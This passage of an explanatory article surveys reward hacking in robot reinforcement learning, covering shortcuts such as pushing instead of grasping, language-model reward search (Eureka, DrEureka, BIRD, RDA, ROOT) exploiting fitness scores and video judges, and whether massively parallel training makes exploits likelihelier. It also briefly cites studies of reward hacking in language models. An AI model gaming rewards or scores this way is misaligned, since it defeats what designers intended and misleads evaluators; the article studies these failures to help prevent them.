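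In RoboTwin's Move Can Pot task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. The demonstrations show it grasping the can, but after reinforcement learning the policy pushed the can into place. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and present it as a new skill the policy discovered, not as a fault.

If the intended task is only to get the can next to the pot, pushing is a legitimate solution and may be better than lifting, because it avoids the grasp and the release, both of which can go wrong. If the instruction didn't ask for a grasp, checking for one would add an unstated requirement. But if the designer wants a robot that can carry an open can of soup or lift a can over an obstacle, pushing exploits a gap in the reward. Pushing also depends on friction between the can and the table, so a push that works in simulation may tip over a real can. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum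 from unwanted shortcuts to welcome inventions and acknowledge that no objective test separates them.

A designer who wants the robot to grasp an object can reward the grasp itself. In its pick-and-place task, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 at the moment of a successful grasp and 1 for placing the object. The robot therefore earns 1.2 if it grasps and places the object, but would earn at most 1 if it pushed the object to the same place. However, the robot still earns 0.2 for a grasp even if it never places the object.

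Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, found a shortcut in the same task that is harder to defend. Their policy shoved the pot towards the can, which left the two next to each other, but the robot had moved the wrong object, much like the arm that moved the table. Deng and colleagues call this reward hacking.

Their remedy adds a measure of quality to the reward:

R = success + 0.2q,

where success is 0 or 1, and q runs from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, q depends on the largest force on any object other than the one the robot is supposed to handle, with gentler contact scoring higher. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, four by shoving the pot with q = 0 and four cleanly with q = 1. Under the original reward, all eight score 1, so GRPO has nothing to compare and discards the group. With the quality term, the clean attempts score 1.2 and the shoves score 1, so the update favours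 the clean ones.

The term suppressed the shortcut in simulation, and the cleaner behaviour carried over to a real robot. However, its influence is limited by design, because a successful shove always earns at least 1 and a careful attempt that fails earns at most 0.2. The term can steer a policy away from shoving only if the policy sometimes succeeds without shoving. It also wouldn't discourage pushing the can, since the robot is supposed to move it.

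### High scores without reading the instruction

Even a correct check can mislead us about what a policy has learned. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy could score well on five widely used benchmarks without the abilities those benchmarks were supposed to measure. They built a small model of about 90 million parameters that received a learned code for each task, in effect a task number, instead of the written instruction.

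On LIBERO, this model scored 99.0, 100, 98.8 and 92.4 per cent on the four groups of tasks, compared with best published results of 99.8, 100, 99.5 and 98.8 per cent. The team tuned the model separately for each group and reported its best checkpoint, which raised its scores somewhat. Even so, a high LIBERO score is not evidence that a policy understands language, because the list of instructions is fixed and a policy can learn what to do for each one.

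The shortcut was weaker on CALVIN, where the model matched some widely used policies but not the best ones. It failed on the other three benchmarks. On RoboTwin 2.0 the model's success rate was about 60 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the best published policy, and on SimplerEnv the model never succeeded.

Jiang and colleagues also found that some policies had adapted to details of the test. CALVIN varies the blocks' starting positions during training but keeps them fixed in its standard test. When the team varied them in the test too, within the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five.

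None of this is reward hacking, because the small model learned by imitation and its robot arm did move the objects to the right places. But it means that results such as the rise from 17 to 92 per cent on LIBERO-Long show that the policy became much better at completing those tasks, not whether it became better at following instructions.

### Few cases from GPU-parallel training

Most well-known manipulation exploits predate massively parallel training. Popov and colleagues used at most 16 parallel workers and solved the full stacking task in under 10 million steps, about a fifteenth of the experience in the ANYmal run. The exploits involving the disabled gripper, the misleading camera angle and the sliding table all date from 2018 or earlier.

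The VLA cases are recent, but they use a different kind of parallelism. Li and colleagues run their simulators as a pool of separate processes, not as thousands of robots in one GPU simulation. Deng and colleagues collect 512 rollouts per update, in 64 groups of eight. Large VLAs take a lot of compute to run, and every step needs new camera images, so these methods collect far fewer attempts than methods that train walking policies.

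*A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (2026) used 4,096 environments in Isaac Lab to train a mobile robot to push boxes and cylinders to a goal. The policy often kept pushing after the object had reached the goal, which moved it away again. Like IndustReal's overlapping pegs, this fault came from GPU-parallel training.

This looks more like a failure to learn than an exploit. The policy often requested movements so far beyond the simulator's limits that small changes to the policy had no effect on the robot, so PPO had difficulty teaching it to slow down. The researchers first retrained the policy to output the commands the simulator had carried out. They then resumed PPO with added rewards for leaving the object at the goal. If the episode had ended as soon as the object arrived, it would have counted as a success, and the problem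 would have been missed.

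## What happens when a language model writes the reward?

In most of the cases so far, a person wrote the reward function, watched what the policy did and corrected the code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent considered the results suboptimal. In the Eureka system, a language model writes several reward functions, PPO trains a policy on each, a program scores the policies, and the language model revises the best function.

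Eureka's search is practical only because training has become so fast. Eureka tries 16 reward functions in each of five rounds and repeats the whole search five times, so it trains up to 400 policies for each task. At 20 minutes per policy, roughly what ANYmal needed, one GPU would take five and a half days. At 82 hours per policy, the shortest training time among the earlier rough-terrain policies, it would take almost four years.

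### One round of Eureka

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's state and actions. They left out any existing reward. Each round then has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each of which reports its components separately. Some don't run, but in every task at least one of the first 16 did.
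2. PPO trains a policy on each working function in Isaac Gym.
3. A separate piece of code, the fitness function, scores the policies. For ANYmal it adds up the errors in walking and turning speed. For a running humanoid it measures only the distance gained.
4. The program keeps the reward function whose policy scored best and describes in text how its components and the fitness score changed during training.
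5. GPT-4 uses this description to write 16 new versions. The prompt advises it to rescale a component that dwarfs the others, for example, and to rewrite or drop one whose value never changes.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a round with eight candidate reward functions instead of 16, for a task in which a simulated arm had to press a button. All eight ran. The best produced a policy that succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The language model then revised the best function, using the training curves of its components, such as the rewards for reaching for the button and pressing it.

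Eureka's reward functions beat the benchmark designers' own on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, without the curves for each reward component, the average result on the nine original Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

### A second optimiser

Eureka contains two optimisers, one inside the other. PPO searches for a policy that earns a high reward, while the outer loop searches for a reward function whose policy earns a high fitness score. If A(R) is the policy that training produces from the reward function R, and F is the fitness function, the outer loop looks for

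R* = arg max F(A(R)), over all reward functions R.

The fitness function is also a proxy for the intended task, so Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking applies to it. If a policy can get a high fitness score without doing the task as intended, the outer loop will keep any reward function that produces that policy. The program selects reward functions by score, so this can happen even if the language model doesn't detect the flaw.

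GPT-4 might write two reward functions for the running humanoid, one with a penalty for motor effort and one without. If the humanoid runs at 5 metres per second with the first and 5.5 with the second (both invented figures), Eureka keeps the second and bases the next 16 versions on it. The penalty disappears because the fitness function measures only distance.

The same flaw affects the comparison with human designers, because Eureka's results use the score that its search maximised. A designer who gave up some speed to protect the motors would score lower. Ma and colleagues also replaced the numerical feedback with written comments from a person who watched the humanoid run. The resulting gait was slightly slower but looked safer and more stable, and a large majority of the 20 people who compared the videos preferred it.

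A task's description can also conflict with the fitness function used to score it. In Eureka's DoorOpenInward task, the official description is to close an open door, but the fitness function counts a success when the door-handle distance exceeds 0.5, which seems to mean that the door is open. GPT-4 is given the description when it writes reward functions, but Eureka selects among them by fitness score.

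### Asking for safety

The follow-up system, DrEureka, addresses the missing penalties. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favours reward functions without safety terms. Adding those terms afterwards is difficult, because a penalty that outweighs the rest of the reward makes the policy overcautious. They put the safety requirements in the prompt instead, so that GPT-4 could balance all the terms together. For the Unitree Go1 robot dog, they asked for a level torso 0.34 metres above the ground, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits.

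GPT-4 also set the ranges for domain randomisation. To find limits for these ranges, a program changed one physical parameter at a time, such as friction, and ran the policy from the reward search at each value. The limits were the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeded, and GPT-4 selected ranges within them. For bounciness, it selected the lower half, and its output gave the reason that the task didn't involve bouncing.

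The team then ran the policies on a real Go1 along a 5-metre track, with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Reward function | Domain randomisation | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | None | 0 |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, without the tested limits | 0.09 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
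| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 versions | 1.83 |

Neither the Eureka policy nor the 1.21 metres per second policy used randomisation, so the difference between them comes from the reward function, which is good evidence that the safety instructions worked. Randomisation helped further, but only with the tested limits. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many tripped the motors' power protection. The average of 1.66 is a fairer result than the best, because the team could identify the best policy only by running all 16 on the robot. The human-designed policy had also learned to walk at a range of speeds, which makes its task a little harder.

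People still had to anticipate what could go wrong. In a second task, where a robot hand turned a cube, simulator inaccuracies sometimes produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed. Ma and colleagues therefore told GPT-4 to encourage a speed of only about 0.25 radians per second, because a reward for turning as fast as possible could have taught the policy to produce false readings.

### High scores for hopping backwards

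By October 2026, researchers had published many variations on Eureka, usually with different language models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, puts 14 methods into one framework, BIRD, and compares six of them, including Eureka, on 21 simulated tasks. Each search trained 40 policies, except for one method that trained four. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the reward functions.

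The six methods performed similarly. REvolve, which evolves several groups of reward functions in parallel instead of keeping a single winner, did best on three of the four benchmarks. The researchers tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. They then combined simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall.

Repeated rounds improved the policies without bringing the generated reward functions closer to the benchmarks' own. Across four methods and the ten Meta-World tasks, the distance between the generated and benchmark rewards shrank significantly in only one of the 40 method-task combinations and grew in ten.

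Two authors then checked whether high-scoring policies behaved as intended. They watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, except on Gym MuJoCo, how natural its movement looked, both on five-point scales. The table compares the benchmark scores with the completion ratings, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings put the clips in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

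| Benchmark | Tasks | Clips | Mean score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Arm moves objects | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple robots, such as Half-Cheetah | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | Arm assists a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | Humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Agreement is weak on the last two benchmarks. On Assistax, the human ratings were more favorable than the score, partly because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient, so the score may be right and the raters wrong. On HumanoidBench, the human ratings were less favorable than the score, and 70 of 73 gave the lowest mark for naturalness. The correlation of 0.26 is hard to interpret because the human ratings hardly varied.

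The high-scoring policies are clearer evidence. HumanoidBench's reward for walking multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed of 1 metre per second and low motor effort. Nine of the 67 policies scored more than 75 per cent on the benchmark's walking or crawling reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some made the robot flail its limbs.

Reinforcement learning sometimes finds strange gaits even when a normal one would score better, so the researchers also tested the reward with two handwritten policies. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward, which doesn't require walking or crawling. Rocking might earn points for speed in the same way that Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle earned reward by circling. Handwritten policies can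 test other rewards too.

On Assistax, a policy that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's main reward, although that reward includes terms for contact force. At one point the robot pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a second reward, which represents the patient's preferences. A real arm might feel a different force from the same movement, because the simulated peak depends on how the contact solver handles overlaps, but the motion is still one no designer would want a robot to learn.

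The human study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. They agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but only moderately on naturalness, at 0.54. Only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings, so most successful policies also looked acceptable. The exploits on HumanoidBench are still convincing because anyone can see that a humanoid rocking in place isn't walking.

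None of this work used Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab or a physical robot. The Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo policies were trained on CPUs. Assistax ran all of its training on a GPU, and the HumanoidBench policies were trained with FastTD3, a fast GPU-based learning algorithm. The study shows that a search over reward functions can exploit a benchmark score, but it doesn't test whether the number of simulated robots matters.

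### Scoring the video instead

Eureka's numerical feedback can look the same for a humanoid that pushes a box and one that throws it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to judge videos of the policies. The system, RDA, first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the box and placing both hands on it. Once the policies are trained, the vision-language model scores each subtask from the video and explains what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward function with the best average score, then uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

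In one run, a humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it to a target. After an early round it succeeded every time, but it leaned on the package with its torso. The vision-language model noticed that the hands were barely touching the box. RDA then added a term to the reward code,

b = min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact),

and multiplied the reward for moving the box by b. If either hand loses contact, b falls to zero and pushing earns nothing. Over the following rounds, the policy's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1. Eureka's policy, which threw the package, scored 0.28.

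On four HumanoidBench object-handling tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's own reward functions. Its success rate of 0.42 was slightly below Eureka's. The two systems were closer on 12 tabletop tasks, at 0.95 and 0.87. In a separate test on one task from each group, the video analysis accounted for most of the improvement, raising the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83.

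RDA's rewards can still produce unwanted behavior. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it, much as Popov and colleagues' grasping reward encouraged their arm to hold on to the brick.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of video to styles of movement. A robot dog told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, and a reward for forward speed wouldn't penalise this. ROOT keeps a record of every reward function it has tried, together with video of the policy's behaviour. If a revision makes the gait worse, the language model can return to an earlier version and change something else. On three gait tasks, removing this record cut average gait accuracy from 51 to 11 per cent. Removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2 per cent.

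Across seven tasks, a panel of three vision-language models gave ROOT's policies an average of 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the best earlier method. Human raters favoured ROOT less decisively, preferring its policies in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons on three of the tasks. Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran a trotting policy on a real Unitree Go2. The diagonal pairs of legs still moved together, and the rhythm was more regular than with Unitree's own controller or a policy trained on a handwritten reward.

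If a video judge replaces the fitness score, the outer loop can exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the score's. ROOT's panel gave 3.94 out of 5 to a trot from LAPP, a competing method, but the same policy scored 0 per cent on a measure calculated from the simulator. That measure multiplies survival, speed tracking, foot coordination and smoothness, so one bad factor can bring it to zero, but a good trot shouldn't fail any of them.

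The BIRD researchers found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5 as a judge. On low-scoring policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, its average error almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23. The judge also scored clips that didn't show the relevant part of the task, which the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. These errors make RDA's average gains less certain, because Lee and colleagues used another vision-language model to measure how well the final policies followed instructions. The package task still shows that video can expose an exploit.

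A judge could make fewer mistakes if it also received measurements that the video doesn't show. BIRD recommends giving it the robot's speed, for example, when the task is about speed. Measuring contact force would also help, since neither a person nor a model can reliably see it.

### An agent that runs the experiments

Language models can also take over the work around the reward function. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* describes how Claude ran more than 70 experiments in Isaac Lab, most with 4,096 simulated robots, to teach a robot dog to walk on rough ground. A person set broad goals, such as tuning two kinds of policy. Claude edited the code, started the training runs on four GPUs, read the logs and decided what to try next.

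Early runs kept freezing, which made the rewards impossible to compare. Claude first suspected that too many robots were the cause, but reducing the number only delayed the freezes. It then changed the terrain and found that PhysX froze on ground with boxes and stair-like shapes. Claude switched to bumpy ground and slopes, which allowed long runs to finish, although some later ones still froze. The change avoided the fault without fixing it, and made the task easier because the robots no longer practised on stairs.

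Claude also made a mistake with the penalties. It copied four reward terms from another project and set strong penalties for tilting, standing at the wrong height and hitting the ground hard. The resulting policies made no progress, and every episode ended with the robot's body touching the ground. One would expect this if falling reduced the reward less than continuing did, although the logs aren't enough to confirm this. Claude then weakened the penalties. After it later increased the rewards for following commands, the best configuration included strong penalties for height and tilt.

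Another policy hardly ever fell, but the robot was standing still, so its speed error stayed above 1.4, compared with less than 0.3 for the better policies. Claude eventually concentrated on the other type of policy. Survival alone would have been a poor score for an outer loop to maximise.

The clearest warning is that the total reward can rise while the policy gets worse. Late in the project, Claude raised the weights on the two tracking terms from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4. The reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the speed error also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282. Multiplying 153.4 by 8/7 gives about 175, so the larger weights can explain the whole increase in reward. Comparing rewards would have led Claude to choose the worse policy, but it compared speed errors and kept the earlier configuration.

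The training logs don't show whether a gait would damage a real robot, even when the speed error is low. Repeating the best configuration gave exactly the same reward and speed error, which suggests that the runs shared a random seed. If so, the repeats reveal little about how often the same reward function would produce a different gait.

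## Does training thousands of robots at once make exploits more likely?

Training thousands of robots at once probably does make exploits more likely, mainly because it makes so much training practical. No published study seems to have varied the number of simulated robots and counted the exploits. Several teams have varied the number and measured reward, but reward rises both when a policy gets better at the task and when it finds an exploit. The answer therefore has to rely on arithmetic and related experiments.

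For an exploit to persist, a robot has to find it by chance during training, the update has to reinforce it, and people have to miss it. More training gives more opportunities for the first two. Whether people miss the exploit depends on how often they check the policy and correct its reward or simulator.

### Meeting a rare exploit

Suppose one episode in 100,000 contains an exploit by chance, such as a foot landing at the exact angle that makes the contact solver throw the robot forwards. If episodes are independent, the chance that at least one of N episodes contains it is

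1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ.

The table compares 64 robots with 4,096. For simplicity, each robot completes one episode per round, and one update follows.

| | 64 robots | 4,096 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the exploit in a round | 0.06% | 4% |
| Expected episodes per meeting | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rounds needed for that many episodes | 1,563 | 24 |
| Weight of one meeting in the averaged update | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

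The larger group needs the same number of episodes to find the exploit, but it completes them in far fewer rounds. Because a GPU simulates all the robots together, the exploit also appears much sooner in real time.

The ANYmal run lasted about 147 million steps, or 147,456 full-length episodes. If the exploit has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in each episode, it has a 77 per cent chance of occurring at least once during the run. The chance would be the same for 64 robots trained for the same total number of steps, but the training would take so long that most teams would stop earlier.

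The weakest assumption is that the chance of finding an exploit stays fixed during training. PPO draws each action from a normal distribution around the policy's preferred action. A value at least four standard deviations above that action comes up about once in 32,000 draws. With 12 joints and 4,096 robots there are 49,152 draws per time step, so at least one joint gets a command that extreme in most steps. If training halves the standard deviation, the same command is eight standard deviations away and comes up about once in 10¹⁵ draws, which is too rare for any realistic number of robots to make up for. A policy is therefore most likely to find an exploit that needs such a command early, while its movements are still very random, or later if learning shifts its preferred actions towards it.

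Some evidence from language models suggests that a model may not learn an exploit if it rarely tries the behaviour involved. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on scores with known biases built in. The model learned to exploit some of the biases, but in two settings it never did. The researchers suspect that the behaviour was too rare in those settings for the model to discover without much longer training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that more attempts per problem can make hacking start earlier in models trained to write code.

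### Turning one lucky episode into a habit

An update that averages over 4,096 episodes gives a single lucky episode 64 times less weight than an update that averages over 64. Whether this makes an exploit less likely to take over depends on whether the two batch sizes are compared over the same number of updates or the same number of episodes. Suppose the exploit occurs about once in 100,000 episodes. Over 1,563 updates, it occurs about once with the smaller batch and 64 times with the larger, so the total push towards it is the same. Over 100,000 episodes, it occurs about once with either batch, and the push is 64 times weaker with the larger. These are only rough estimates, because the optimisers that train neural networks rescale their steps.

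The timing also differs. With 64 robots, the policy gets one fairly strong push and then waits an average of 1,563 rounds for the next, during which ordinary updates may undo the first. With 4,096 robots, the policy gets a weak push about every 24 rounds.

If the pushes do add up, the exploit can spread quickly, because PPO has more examples to reinforce as the exploit becomes more common. Suppose the exploit depends on one action, and each update makes that action 20 per cent more likely, which is the limit beyond which PPO normally gives no credit for a further increase. The action's probability would rise from 1 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 2 in 60 updates, since 1.2⁶⁰ is about 56,000. At the speed of the ANYmal run, 60 updates take 48 seconds.

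An action's probability can rise by more than the 20 per cent limit. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, point out that PPO stops crediting an action only after its probability has passed the limit, so one large step can overshoot. The probability of an exploit that needs ten unusual actions in a row can also grow faster than that of each action, because all ten become more likely at once. If each action's probability rises by 20 per cent, the whole sequence becomes about 6.2 times as likely (1.2¹⁰).

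How strongly PPO reinforces an exploit also depends on what the robot usually scores, because PPO compares each result with the critic's prediction. An exploit that scores 29 points beats the prediction by 1 if the robot already scores 28 by walking, but by 27 if it usually falls over and scores 2. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested a similar effect in language models by limiting how many correct answers could count towards each update. Hacking took over sooner as the limit fell from 50 to 10. For robots, this is another reason to expect reward hacking early in training, or on tasks that are too hard for the policy.

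#### Small gains that are always available

Many exploits, such as dragging a knee for a slightly higher reward, are available in every episode. Such a small gain is hard for the optimiser to distinguish from the ordinary variation between episodes.

The uncertainty in an average reward falls with the square root of the number of episodes. If the reward varies by 20 per cent from one episode to the next, the average is uncertain by 20/√64 = 2.5 per cent over 64 episodes and by 0.3 per cent over 4,096. If dragging a knee raises the reward by 1 per cent, that gain is hidden by noise with 64 robots but easy to detect with 4,096. PPO doesn't compare dragging and not dragging this directly, but its estimate of which actions raise the reward becomes more accurate in the same way.

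A larger batch dilutes the effect of a rare physics glitch, but it makes a small, permanent gap in the reward function easier to exploit. The dragging legs and scraped calves in walking policies come from such reward gaps.

### Keeping the best of several policies

Some methods select between policies as well as averaging over episodes. *SAPG* (Singla, Agarwal and Pathak, 2024) compared its method with DexPBT, which divided 24,576 environments among six policies and trained each with PPO under different settings. At regular intervals, DexPBT replaced the worst policies with copies of the best and randomly changed their settings.

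One lucky episode hardly affects this ranking, because each policy's score is an average over thousands of environments. But if a policy has learned to use an exploit regularly and comes top as a result, the next round of copying spreads the exploit immediately. Suppose each of the six has a 10 per cent chance of learning it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 per cent.

Evolutionary search like the one that produced Karl Sims's clapping creatures is even riskier, because it can keep an individual based on very few trials. Eureka's search over reward functions also keeps the best of many policies.

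Singla and colleagues wanted to use the experience of all six policies instead of discarding the losers. They had found that PPO stops benefiting from larger batches, because with more than 10,000 environments a single policy makes many robots do nearly the same thing. Their method, SAPG, trains one leader and five followers, each in its own 4,096 environments. The leader also learns from the followers' experience, with each action weighted by

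(probability under the leader) / (probability under the follower).

If a follower takes an action 10 per cent of the time and the leader would take it 0.1 per cent of the time, the weight is 0.01. The leader can therefore learn an exploit that a follower has found, but behaviour very different from the leader's own has little effect on its training.

In one Isaac Gym task, a robot arm and hand had to pick up an object and turn it to a series of target poses. After 20 billion training steps, the leader achieved up to 38.6 successes per episode, compared with 23.2 for DexPBT and 2.9 for PPO. The robots had also visited a wider range of states than PPO's. Singla and colleagues note that the task allows many unplanned strategies, such as using the table or gravity to turn the object. These strategies are legitimate if the aim is only to reach the pose. A grip that relied on fingers sinking into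 the object would also count as a success, and the study doesn't report looking for one.

More variety doesn't always help. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, found that some of SAPG's followers drifted so far from the leader that their experience became almost useless to it. They measured this with the effective sample size, which falls when a few samples carry most of the weight. On a task where a robot hand turns a cube, it was only 2 per cent of the actual sample size. Their method penalises followers for moving too far from the leader, which raised the figure to between 76 and 94 per cent. It also rewards followers for behaving differently from each other. On the arm-and-hand task, it reached 43.8 successes per episode, compared with 38.8 for SAPG in the same experiment.

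Followers that stay close to the leader explore less, so they are less likely to find an exploit, but the leader can more easily learn any exploit they do find. Shitanda and colleagues measured success, reward and the distance between policies, but not exploits, so we can't tell from their results which effect is stronger.

### When the robots aren't independent

The formula for the probability of meeting an exploit treats the 4,096 episodes as independent. If robots tend to meet the same accident together, there are fewer independent chances. In the extreme case, where robots in groups of 32 always share an accident, 4,096 robots provide 128 independent chances, and the run behaves like a much smaller one. The probability of meeting the exploit in a round is then only 0.13 per cent, but when it happens, 32 robots meet it at once and make up 1/128 of the update.

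Robots can affect each other physically when they share terrain. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trained 2,048 simulated robots to retreat when the ground gives way. Sharing one piece of terrain among several robots saves memory, but a robot may then arrive at ground that another has already broken. Among episodes that reached the opening, this interference occurred in about 28 per cent with two robots per terrain, 73 per cent with eight, and over 90 per cent with 32 or more. The policies trained on shared terrain therefore learned partly from situations that a robot on its own would never cause. Success in a second simulator fell from about 70 per cent without sharing to about 50 per cent with two robots per terrain and 35 per cent with 32 or more.

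Robots that are simulated independently can still go through their episodes in step. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) examines what happens when all robots start their episodes together and contribute only a short slice to each update. In a task where a robot arm stacks one cube on another, an episode lasts 100 steps. With 25 steps per update, the first batch contains only the beginnings of episodes, the fourth contains only the ends, and the fifth returns to the beginnings. While the policy trains on one stage, it forgets what it learned about the others.

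Their remedy is to start the robots at different points in the episode, so that every batch contains all the stages. Without it, increasing the number of robots beyond about 1,024 no longer reduced the time needed to learn stacking. In a task where a humanoid carries a box, training became much slower at 6,144. With staggered starts, adding robots kept making training faster up to the largest numbers tested, over 6,000. Staggering made little difference to a walking humanoid, because robots that fall at random times soon reach different stages of the episode anyway.

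Bharthulwar and colleagues measured success, reward and training time, but didn't test whether staggered starts make exploits easier to learn. Their explanation implies that they could. If an exploit is possible only near the end of an episode, synchronised robots can encounter it in only one batch out of four, and the policy may forget it before the next opportunity. Staggered starts would let the policy practise it continuously. They could therefore help a policy learn to drop a cube in a way that wrongly passes the success check, just as they help it learn to put the cube down.

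### What happens to reward as the number of robots grows

Rudin and colleagues ran the best-known test of how the number of robots affects training. At each of three batch sizes, they trained between 128 and 16,384 simulated ANYmal robots at once, repeating every setting five times. Every run had 1,500 updates, so runs with the same batch size used the same amount of experience. With a batch of 98,304 samples, 128 robots each take 768 steps between updates, or about 15 seconds of walking, while 16,384 robots each take only 6 steps, or 0.12 seconds.

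Total reward was highest with an intermediate number of robots. It declined slowly with fewer robots, probably because consecutive time steps from the same robot are so similar that the batch contains less information. It fell sharply with too many, because PPO can't estimate an action's value from only the few hundredths of a second that follow it. With larger batches, reward was higher and the sharp fall began at a higher number of robots. The best compromise between reward and training time was 2,048 to 4,096 robots.

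This experiment comes close to answering the question because it separates the number of robots from the amount of experience. But the team measured total reward and didn't report whether faults such as dragging legs were more common with 4,096 robots than with 128. A policy that gained reward by dragging a leg would have appeared slightly higher on the graph.

*NavIsaacLab* (2026) repeated the test for robots that find their way through simulated crowds. With the batch size held constant, using more robots again shortened training and raised the final reward. The researchers attribute the higher reward to the greater variety of situations in each batch. They didn't count exploits either.

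#### Wider exploration from the same amount of data

*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared 8 environments that ran for 128 steps between updates with 128 environments that ran for 8. PPO collected 1,024 samples between updates in both settings. On ten Atari games, agents trained with 128 environments earned more reward and reached a wider range of game states. Three Isaac Gym tasks showed the same tendency. The benefit on Atari was slight for a different algorithm, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly.

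Mayor and colleagues also argue that parallel environments make it easier to encounter rare but informative events, such as the chains of lucky moves needed to make progress in the game Montezuma's Revenge. For PPO, a glitch that earns reward is the same kind of event. In the simple probability model, the number of robots makes no difference once the number of episodes is fixed. Mayor and colleagues suggest it might matter because separate environments start from different situations and take different random turns, so the same amount of data covers more possibilities. However, they measured coverage and reward rather than exploits, and most of the extra states a policy visits contain no exploit.

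#### A million environments

Beukman and colleagues explain that PPO often stops improving because the policy changes too much in response to each batch's noisy estimate of which changes would help. It then jumps around a good solution without settling on it. Running more environments reduces the noise, and in PPO it also tends to make the policy change less for each sample collected.

One experiment trained policies on Kinetix, a benchmark of randomly generated tasks in two-dimensional simulated physics, and measured the share of a fixed set of random tasks that each policy solved. With the usual setup of about 2,000 environments, that share stopped rising before 10 billion steps and then fell slightly. With more than a million environments on 128 GPUs, it kept rising up to a trillion steps.

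The effect of the extra data also depends on how it is used. PPO splits each batch into minibatches and updates the network after each one. Beukman and colleagues recommend using extra data to add minibatches rather than enlarge them. When they reduced the minibatch size in Singla and colleagues' robot experiments from 98,304 samples to the simulator's default of 16,384, both PPO and SAPG improved and the gap between them narrowed. The larger minibatches had therefore caused part of PPO's apparent limit at 24,576 environments.

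The results suggest that small-scale training has an accidental safeguard, because a policy that stops improving early may never refine a movement precisely enough to exploit a small error in the physics. That safeguard weakens with a million environments. Rare exploits also have more chances to occur. A trillion steps would make up a billion episodes of 1,000 steps each, so an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 episodes would occur 10,000 times. But Beukman and colleagues studied tasks that give frequent reward and left tasks that depend on rare discoveries to future work.

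### How much training in total

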